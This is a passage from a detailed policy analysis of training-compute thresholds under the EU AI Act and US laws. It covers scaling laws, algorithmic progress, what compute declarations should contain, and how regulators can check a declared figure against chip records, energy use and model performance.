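| Recall of obscure facts | Total parameters, together with how often the training text states the fact | No study has compared models with equal loss |
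| Keeping general skills through fine-tuning | Neither; the learning rates and the degree of overtraining matter more | Seen mainly in models with one to three billion parameters |
| Tolerance of low precision | Neither, as far as anyone has shown | Almost all the evidence is indirect |
| Reasoning after post-training | Neither; the post-training method and the recipe matter more | The base model may first need a low enough loss |

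The table implies that the two models with a predicted loss of 1.912 would score similarly on most benchmarks before fine-tuning. If Li's relationship between size and recall holds at equal loss, the 312-billion-parameter model would score about 10 points higher on Li's factual questions than the 78-billion-parameter one. The smaller model might also lose more in fine-tuning, since it was trained on about 1,200 tokens per parameter, compared with 17 for the larger one. The smaller model would still have the higher declared total.

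## Whether a compute threshold still picks out the most capable models

A regulator can use a training-compute total to find models that deserve a closer look or to measure how capable a model is. The first use only requires the most capable models to be above a threshold, so a much rougher indicator of capability is enough. The 312-billion-parameter and 78-billion-parameter models have the same predicted loss, but their totals differ by a factor of 4.5. Although this makes compute a poor measure of their capability, a threshold of 5 × 10^24 would still put both on the same side.

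### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a filter but not as a measure, because they consider compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. The cost of training also rises with compute, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to trigger notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

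They also argue that a threshold is hard to get around, because less compute gives a weaker model when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. That agrees with the limit on how low the loss can go with a given amount of compute, but developers often change their architectures and algorithms.

One of their recommendations has become harder to defend. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If an extra 1% can do that, total training compute is a poor guide to capability whether or not it includes fine-tuning.

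Erben and colleagues want a threshold that only the 10 to 20 most advanced models exceed. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk and the regulator can examine only a limited number of models. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI lists the largest known run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

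Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. To keep up with the leading models, a regulator would have to raise a threshold of 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. To keep covering every model above a fixed level of capability, it would have to lower the threshold, because developers reach that level with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the threshold would have to be 10^23 after two years, which is the EU's threshold for general-purpose models of any kind. The AI Act is closer to the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

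### The case against relying on compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds shortsighted and expects them not to reduce risk. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also noted that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26, so lawmakers were acting on a belief about future models. Grok 3, which xAI released about seven months later, in February 2025, did meet the threshold.

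Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules and overlooks how a threshold can be useful. I think their reply only partly succeeds.

If the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain, compute can't be used to measure risk, but it could still work as a filter, which needs only a rough correlation. That correlation may have become too loose even for a filter, and this argument does not settle whether it has.

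Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts thresholds as a pre-screen but objects that they ignore inference, such as longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model answering in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute on each answer, but these figures are illustrative and Ansari gives no experiment to support them. *Beyond Training* also cites a list of four ways around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute for inference. The first three start from already trained weights, and the EU's cumulative total generally counts the compute used to produce those weights, but it does not count extra inference.

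Adding inference compute to the total would be difficult because nobody knows before release how much users will need, and the same model can use little compute for one customer and a lot for another. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern already seen in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy by about the same number of points. A regulator could instead test the model with a large amount of compute for each answer, but that would be a capability test rather than a compute threshold.

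Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds depend on pre-training being the main source of new capabilities, and that this was ceasing to be true. Epoch AI's figures partly support the argument. Its index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But training compute has also kept growing, so developers have added a second source of progress without giving up the first. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms.

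### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Estimates of the yearly reduction differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained small models with old and new designs and extrapolated the differences to larger runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated progress in inference by taking the fall in the price of running open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each benchmark score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range from earlier research,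 and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that includes data and post-training.

| Source | Yearly saving in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | Pre-training algorithms, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | Compute for equivalent performance |
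| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times | Running open models |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | All training, for models from 2023 to 2025 |

The broader figures are the relevant ones for a regulator, who cares whether a model is capable, regardless of whether the improvement came from its architecture or its data. They are also the least certain. Epoch AI says that researchers often don't know a model's training compute, that few benchmarks stay useful for long, and that some published trend lines rest on a handful of models. Its own guess of a tenfold gain per year would imply a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which it finds hard to explain by algorithms alone. A commenter on the full version of MIRI's post objected that later models are more likely to have been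 tuned to the benchmarks, and the person who replied agreed that this was an important limitation.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older design, to match it at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If savings do grow with compute, small runs benefit less than the average suggests, and fewer capable models will appear far below a threshold. Most of the total gain that the paper extrapolates came from the move to transformers and the rebalancing of parameters and data that followed Chinchilla. Part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress was therefore the correction of a poor split between parameters and data.

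Under Epoch AI's best guess of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10^25 FLOP about 20 months after Grok 4 was trained. If the compute needed fell 50-fold each year, this would take one year. If it halved each year, it would take more than five and a half years.

Progress that every developer shares does not change which models are the most capable at any given time. It matters for a compute threshold only when some developers are ahead of others, or when the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of danger. The problem is already serious for thresholds meant to mark a level of danger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will become widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would need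 about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than any of the open models in the earlier table used.

### Better models with smaller totals

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

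Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning post-training, which it estimates can replace about nine-tenths of pre-training compute at the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments while competitors were ahead in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

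The gain from reasoning training is partly a one-off. It took little compute because post-training started from a small base, and Epoch AI expected post-training compute to grow until tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. After that, further gains would noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without publishing the parameter or token counts needed to test this prediction.

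DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer example of a capable model below a compute threshold, because the company published its figures. Pre-training and post-training together took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25. R1 seemed to catch up within months with OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI thinks took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed more of the most capable models than the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models used less than about 6 × 10^25 and fell below the American threshold.

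### The errors ranked by size

The table ranks the sources of error in compute estimates for models near the 10^25 threshold. Overestimates subject models to scrutiny they did not need, but only underestimates let capable models stay below the threshold.

| Source of error | Approximate size | Effect of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 10 times for each year between two models | Understates the newer model |
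| Compute spent when answering | Unmeasured; 100 times in Ansari's illustration | Understates |
| Distillation | More than 30 times in one early case | Understates the student |
| Reasoning post-training | About 10 times, mostly once | Understates |
| Split between data and parameters | Up to about 5 times at 1,200 tokens per parameter | Overstates |
| Measurement | 1.4 times on average between the two methods | Either |

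The effects overlap, so their sizes cannot be multiplied together. Epoch AI's tenfold yearly figure already includes post-training, and much of the gain from better data may come from synthetic data and distillation. The distillation figure comes from DistilBERT, a small and old model, and a student can't gain that much from a teacher only slightly better than itself. For very small models, the split between data and parameters can matter more than the table suggests. The total compute for the Commission's Model C is about 80 times that of its compute-optimal equivalent.

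Measurement error is the smallest of these problems, although it has the most detailed rules. A provider that reduces it from 40% to 10% makes the legal trigger more reliable but gives the regulator hardly any more information about capability. The split between data and parameters can have a large effect, but an inefficient split makes compute overstate a model's capability, so it cannot explain a model like R1, which is more capable than its compute suggests.

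Tools are missing from the table because nobody has expressed their value in training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, with no additional training. It also says that if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time, but they cannot do the same for post-training, distillation and inference until researchers know how much each contributes.

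### How many models exceed each line

The most detailed public list, from Epoch AI, dates from about mid-2025. It includes 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22. Only Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate.

When a developer published too little information, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates had an average error of a factor of 2.2. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24. The method overstates the compute of efficient models. It also makes Epoch AI's list weak evidence that compute tracks capability, because Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their benchmark scores.

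*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. It forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Assuming steady growth from Epoch AI's count of 33, there would now be about 55 to 85 models above 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave 10 and its aggressive scenario gave 80. At a steady rate, the central projection reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts use the same Epoch AI database. Both may also be too high if leading developers keep getting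 more from smaller runs, or too low because the database leaves out less prominent models and does not count post-trained variants separately.

These projections are a problem for the proposal to move the EU line to 10^26. In mid-2025, far fewer known models were above that line than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover, and the central projection for next month is about 30. A line fixed there would have covered the intended number for roughly a year. Kumar and Manning found that a line tied to the largest run would bring in a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one unusually large run would raise the line for everyone, even if its results were disappointing.

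### Contesting the presumption and designating a model

In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities if training compute overstates them, and the Commission can designate a model whose training compute understates its capabilities.

A provider that contests its model's classification can point to how training compute was split between parameters and data, as the developer of the 78-billion-parameter model could. But loss predicted from that split rests on a long extrapolation. Test results show more directly how the model compares with the most advanced ones, which is the legal question. The split can still help explain why a model with high total training compute scores poorly, which makes the scores more believable.

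The Commission can designate a model under Article 51(1)(b) on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, with separate entries for the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. It also lists the types of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach among business users and individuals. The Commission can therefore consider the split between parameters and data, which a compute total doesn't show, but the annex gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria.

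Erben and colleagues see this route as a reason why the threshold need not be perfect. Caputo is less confident. A regulator with a small staff can easily use the threshold to decide which models to examine, so in practice it may matter more than the word "presumed" suggests. Designation works well while a few known companies build all the leading models, but it gets harder when many companies can build them with modest compute.

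A provider that contests its model's classification has a reason to act and holds all the evidence. Below 10^25 FLOP, providers have no duty to notify, so the Commission has to find capable models itself, probably from public test results. It can ask for the technical documentation, but developers of open-source models such as R1 may be exempt from keeping it.

The three American laws exclude any foundation model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the laws would exclude it.

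## What a declaration should contain

The European Commission can consider the split between parameters and data when it judges a model, but it may not receive the figures that show the split. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to send its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission advises only providers that contest the classification to add the number of parameters and training examples, along with details such as the architecture, training techniques and expected input length.

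### What developers already have to record

The technical documentation that most providers must keep is more detailed. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents, which include the number of parameters, the number of data points, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. Providers hand it over only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it for itself or for a national authority.

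The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, comes with a standard form for this information. The *Model Documentation Form* sets a different level of detail for each reader:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | Range, such as 50 to 100 billion | Same range |
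| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | Range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Method of estimating compute | Description | Description | Nothing |

The form has no separate fields for active parameters, tokens processed or compute by phase. Multiplying its figures for parameters and training data would give a compute estimate 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3, which uses few of its parameters for each token, and far too low for the Commission's Model G, which repeated its data. A developer could explain both points in the form's free-text boxes but is not required to.

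None of the three American laws appears to require a developer to report its compute. California's transparency report, for example, covers a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Each developer calculates its own total compute, which determines whether a law applies.

In the EU, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request from the AI Office, including a wrong compute figure, can bring the same maximum fines as breaches of the other duties. The office sent its first such requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Compute was not the main subject of either set, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from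 the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which they cannot do without a compute estimate.

### When to notify

Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify from when it knows that its model will cross the threshold. If the planned total is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks therefore start before the large pre-training run.

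If the planned total is below the threshold, the provider has to monitor its actual and expected compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later adds two rounds of reinforcement learning that take 0.6 × 10^24 each. The first round brings the total to 9.6 × 10^24 and the second to 1.02 × 10^25. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the second round will go ahead, even if the round has not begun. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

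The guidelines are less clear about plans just under the threshold. A provider may have to notify once it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", but a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 is told only to monitor. A plan for 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP fits both descriptions, because a small overrun would push it past the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators set a clear standard for how certain a provider has to be.

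Erben and colleagues compare six moments at which a developer could notify, from infrastructure planning, up to a year before training, to the end of the run. They prefer the moment when the developer commits its chips to pre-training, which they place between a few days and four weeks before the run starts. By then the developer has finished its small-scale experiments and can estimate the total compute with confidence, but has not yet used most of it. A developer that updates one model continuously has no such moment, so they suggest that it notify when it commits to a training plan that would cross the threshold within a set period.

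A compute figure given before training is a forecast, so Erben and colleagues propose that the developer send a fuller submission when training ends and another when the model is final. The Commission requires neither, but the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date.

### What a reader needs to interpret the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for the whole-development approach to counting. They want developers to itemise their compute and justify every estimate and exemption, so that an auditor can check the account as they would a company's finances. For example, a developer could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, but would have to show that the work had not also made the model more capable.

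An itemised account is useful whichever counting rule a regulator adopts, because a reader can add or remove items to apply a different rule. The table lists the items a reader would need, with the source of each. Nobody seems to have proposed the last item before, so it is marked as proposed here.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Who requires or proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total and method | To compare the model with the threshold | European Commission, in every notification |
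| Uncertainty | To see whether the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold | European Commission, but only in the provider's own records |
| Compute for each phase, including synthetic data | To apply another counting rule | Casper and colleagues; Erben and colleagues for the training phases |
| Compute left out, with reasons | To apply another counting rule | Casper and colleagues |
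| Total parameters | To judge the model's size and its capacity for stored facts | AI Act, Annex XI |
| Active parameters | To recalculate the total | Erben and colleagues |
| Tokens processed and input lengths, by phase | To recalculate the total | Erben and colleagues |
| Unique tokens | To see how much of the compute went on repeated data | *Model Documentation Form*, if "size" means the data set without repeats |
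| Chips, hours and measured utilisation | To make a second estimate | Erben and colleagues |
| Tokens per parameter and compute-optimal equivalent | To judge how far the split makes the total overstate performance | Proposed here |

### An example declaration

A hypothetical developer has trained a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. An EU notification requires only the first two lines of its declaration.

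| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cumulative training compute | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Method | Operations per token × tokens for each phase, with attention included in pre-training |
| Uncertainty | 10% either way, or 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Second estimate, from chip records | 1.6 × 10^25, from 12.5 million H100 hours at a measured utilisation of 35%, counted work only |
| Parameters | 70 billion, all active |
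| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion processed, of which 26 trillion unique and 4 trillion seen a second time |
| Input length | 4,096 tokens |
| Compute for pre-training | 13.1 × 10^24 |
| Compute for private synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^24, for 4 trillion tokens generated and 3 trillion kept, using another company's open model with 100 billion active parameters |
| Compute for fine-tuning | 0.01 × 10^24, for 20 billion tokens |
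| Compute for reinforcement learning | 0.49 × 10^24, for 2 trillion tokens generated and 0.5 trillion trained on |
| Left out under the Commission's rules | Training a reward model, 0.3 × 10^24; abandoned trial runs, 4 × 10^25; recomputation, not measured |
| Tokens per parameter | 430 |
| Compute-optimal equivalent | 5.3 × 10^24, for pre-training only, using the refitted scaling law |

From the first two lines, the Commission would know only that the model is 40% over the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the true figure could be as low as 9.8 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. The developer's narrower error margin rules that out, and the chip records support that margin.

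Unlike the total, the breakdown by phase also shows that pre-training alone takes the model over the threshold, so the model's status does not depend on how a regulator treats synthetic data. The total would be 1.36 × 10^25 under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose. It would be at least 5.5 × 10^25 under the whole-development approach, mostly because of the trial runs.

With only the documentation form, the AI Office would see 70 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3.5 × 10^24 less than the declared total. The office could not tell whether the gap came from an error, an undisclosed training phase or heavy repetition. The longer declaration shows that nearly half of the gap comes from the 4 trillion repeated tokens and the rest from attention, synthetic data and post-training. Tokens in a second pass improve a model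 almost as much as new ones, so the repeats barely affect the comparison with other models. If the developer had instead made 30 passes over one trillion tokens, the total would be almost the same, but the model would probably be much worse.

The last two lines describe how pre-training compute was split between parameters and tokens. Under the refitted law, the best split of the same compute would be 351 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. The model has a fifth of those parameters, so it used about 2.4 times as much compute as its predicted loss required. A model with about 225 billion parameters and 3.9 trillion tokens could have reached that loss with 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, although it would cost more than three times as much to run. The split matters if the provider contests the classification, because the Commission then considers how well the total indicates that a model is among the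 most advanced, and how far the total exceeds the threshold.

### Why the adjusted figure should not replace the total

The example's compute-optimal equivalent is about half the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer might argue that the model should not count as exceeding the threshold. But the equivalent depends on which published fit the developer uses. The table applies four of the fits described earlier to the same 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, excluding attention. The best ratios for the last three fits are extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

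| Fit | Best tokens per parameter | Factor by which the total overstates performance | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla refit | 17 | 2.4 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| Coupled law, Farseer runs | 20 to 40 | 2.2 to 1.6 | 5.8 to 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Coupled law, SK-Grid runs | 80 | 1.6 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Separate-terms law, Farseer runs | 380 | 1.0 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Under the last fit, the model is hardly overtrained and its equivalent is above the threshold. A developer whose legal duties depended on the equivalent would have a strong incentive to choose the first fit. It could also commission its own fit, which a regulator could not easily check without training hundreds of models.

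The equivalent also does not measure the quality of the data or training methods, because it compares the model with another trained on the same data by the same methods. A developer with unusually good data could therefore declare a low equivalent for a model that beats competitors with much larger totals. Correcting for a poor split between data and parameters can only lower the figure, because a poor split can only make the total overstate performance. A regulator that corrected for the split but not for better algorithms or distillation would release some overtrained models from scrutiny without catching any of the capable models that the total misses.

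The developer of a mixture-of-experts model should leave the line blank and declare tokens per active and per total parameter instead.

A regulator should therefore use the raw total to decide whether the duties apply, and the equivalent to help decide what to examine next. In the example, the regulator might spend less time on the model's knowledge of obscure technical facts and more on how cheaply others could run it at scale. The regulator would still need test results to know what the model can do.

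### Trade secrets, burden and data volume

Developers have an interest in keeping these figures private, because a competitor that knew a model's active parameters, token counts and compute by phase would learn much of the developer's strategy. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes even the compute total as potentially "highly sensitive". Chip records reveal less, but they do not show the split between data and parameters.

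Confidential filing resolves much of this objection. The AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, and under the Code of Practice the AI Office can request only items it strictly needs for its tasks. This limit could also make the longer declaration harder to obtain, because the office would have to justify each item.

Ranges would protect developers further and still reveal the split between parameters and data. A national authority would learn from the form that the example model has 50 to 100 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^13 training tokens, or 300 to 600 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, the compute total would then overstate performance by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9, compared with 2.4 from the exact figures. The same ranges give a compute total of 9 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide to show whether the model is over the threshold. The AI Office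 therefore needs exact figures, while ranges would be enough for the public. The form currently has a range only for total parameters, so it would need another for active parameters.

The extra work is modest for a developer near 10^25 FLOP, which has to estimate each phase anyway to reach a cumulative total. Erben and colleagues also expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of compute because it is so expensive. The longer declaration would be harder to justify for a small company near 10^23 FLOP, so a regulator could reasonably require it only above, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

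Synthetic data is the most difficult item to declare. Industry objected in its submission that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic text that ends up in the final training mixture. The Commission's final rule does not require them to, because it counts the compute for everything generated for the data set, including what the developer discards. A developer still needs to record how many tokens it generated and with which model.

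The submission also argues that data volume is a poor proxy for capability because quality matters more. That is a good reason not to set a threshold in tokens, but a compute total also depends on the volume of data, regardless of its quality. If a declaration lists the token count separately, readers can see how much of the total came from data and ask how good that data was.

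## How to check a declared figure

A regulator can test a declared total in several ways, from a calculation on paper to an inspection of the training run. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What the regulator needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the total | Active parameters, tokens and input length for each phase | Mistakes, such as uncounted repeats |
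| Compare it with chip records | Chip type, chip-hours and measured utilisation | A missing phase or gross under-reporting |
| Compare it with energy use and cloud bills | Energy data for the run, or a cloud company's cooperation | False chip-hours |
| Compare it with the model's performance | Access to the model, and similar models with known compute | Large gaps, which may have innocent causes |
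| Inspect the run or hear from staff | Saved copies of the model, data logs or a whistleblower | Deliberate false reporting |

To see how much each check can catch, suppose that the developer in the last section's example, whose true cumulative total was 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, claims 20 trillion pre-training tokens instead of 30 trillion and leaves out its synthetic data. Its claimed total falls to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it does not notify the European Commission. The Commission would see the figure only if it asked for the technical documentation.

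### Arithmetic and chip records

The recalculated total consists of 8.4 × 10^24 for parameters and tokens, 0.3 × 10^24 for attention and 0.5 × 10^24 for post-training. It matches the declared figure because the developer correctly added up the false inputs it supplied.

The check is stronger when the regulator obtains the parameter count independently. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model. For closed models, the Commission can demand access for evaluation, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), but that access does not necessarily include the parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because a finished model contains no record of it.

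Erben and colleagues suggest comparing this total with one calculated from chip records, and would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. In the example, 12.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 35% utilisation give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.7 times the declared total. The two methods often differ by a factor of 1.4, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. The developer could also close the gap by claiming 21% utilisation, which is within the usual range.

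A tenfold limit is loose near a threshold. A developer could declare 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP while its chip records indicated 9.9 × 10^25, and the gap would still not count as evidence. A regulator should investigate much smaller gaps without treating them as proof. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for the inputs behind each estimate. They acknowledge that comparing documents cannot detect fraud, because the developer writes all of them. To verify a figure directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

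### Energy use and cloud bills

Providers must document the energy used in training, and a regulator can convert it into chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats 10 megawatts as the power for about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the example's run used about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. If the developer had reported that much energy but only 6 million chip-hours, it would have to explain the difference.

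Energy use shows roughly how long the chips ran, but not how efficiently. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the same chip-hours could mean anything from 0.9 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so they cannot reliably show that the declaration is false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring it would raise a false alarm.

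If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company has billing records that the developer did not write. These records give an upper limit on the compute used on those chips, so they are most useful for showing that a developer stayed below a threshold. An H100 needs 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations at its peak 16-bit speed, or 1.4 million at its peak 8-bit speed. A developer that rented fewer than 1.4 million hours could not have reached a 10^25 threshold on the rented H100s, though it could have used other chips as well.

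Cloud companies can also estimate what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that software relying on signals such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

Limited legal jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle than technology. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or work with other governments. As a fallback, they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. These records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer can split a run among several cloud companies, so one company's records may be incomplete.

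### Comparing performance with the total

Erben and colleagues also suggest running scaling laws backwards, from a model's performance to the compute behind it. The regulator can do this in four steps:

1. Give the model and several recent reference models with known training compute the same unpublished tests. Loss values from a published scaling law apply only to the text used to fit it, so the regulator needs its own comparison.
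2. Estimate how much compute a reference model with the best split would need to perform as well. This is the implied compute.
3. Divide the declared pre-training compute by M(k), the factor by which a poor split makes the total overstate performance. This is the expected compute.
4. Divide the implied compute by the expected compute. A ratio well above one is a warning sign.

The false declaration lists 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP excluding attention. Under the refitted law, the best split of that total has 285 billion parameters. The declared model has about a quarter as many, so M(k) is 2.0 and the expected compute is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how a regulator might interpret four possible test results. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so ratios smaller than that mean little.

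| Implied compute (FLOP) | Ratio to declared compute | Ratio to expected compute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No warning |
| 5 × 10^24 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No warning |
| 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Warning only if the regulator knows the split |
| 10^26 | 12 | 23 | Strong warning |

The model in the first row performs far worse than expected for its declared training compute, but this is no reason for suspicion. A poor split of compute between parameters and data, repeated data or a weak training recipe can all lower performance, and a developer has little reason to exaggerate a figure that brings legal duties.

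The third row shows why the split helps. The model's performance is within the usual error of the performance expected from the raw total, but it is much too good for a model with so few parameters. This result depends on the scaling law, and the other published fits put M(k) between 1.0 and 1.8 for this model, which gives ratios of 2.0 to 3.6.

The check would not catch the false declaration in the example. The expected compute for the true 30 trillion tokens is 5.3 × 10^24, only 1.2 times the figure for the declared 20 trillion, because extra tokens improve an overtrained model very little. Even if the developer had used three times the tokens it declared, the ratio would be only 1.7. The same threefold understatement would give a ratio of 3.3 for a model with 300 billion parameters and 2 trillion declared tokens. Performance is therefore a better check on models near the best split between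 parameters and data than on the small, heavily trained models that many developers sell.

### What a warning can mean

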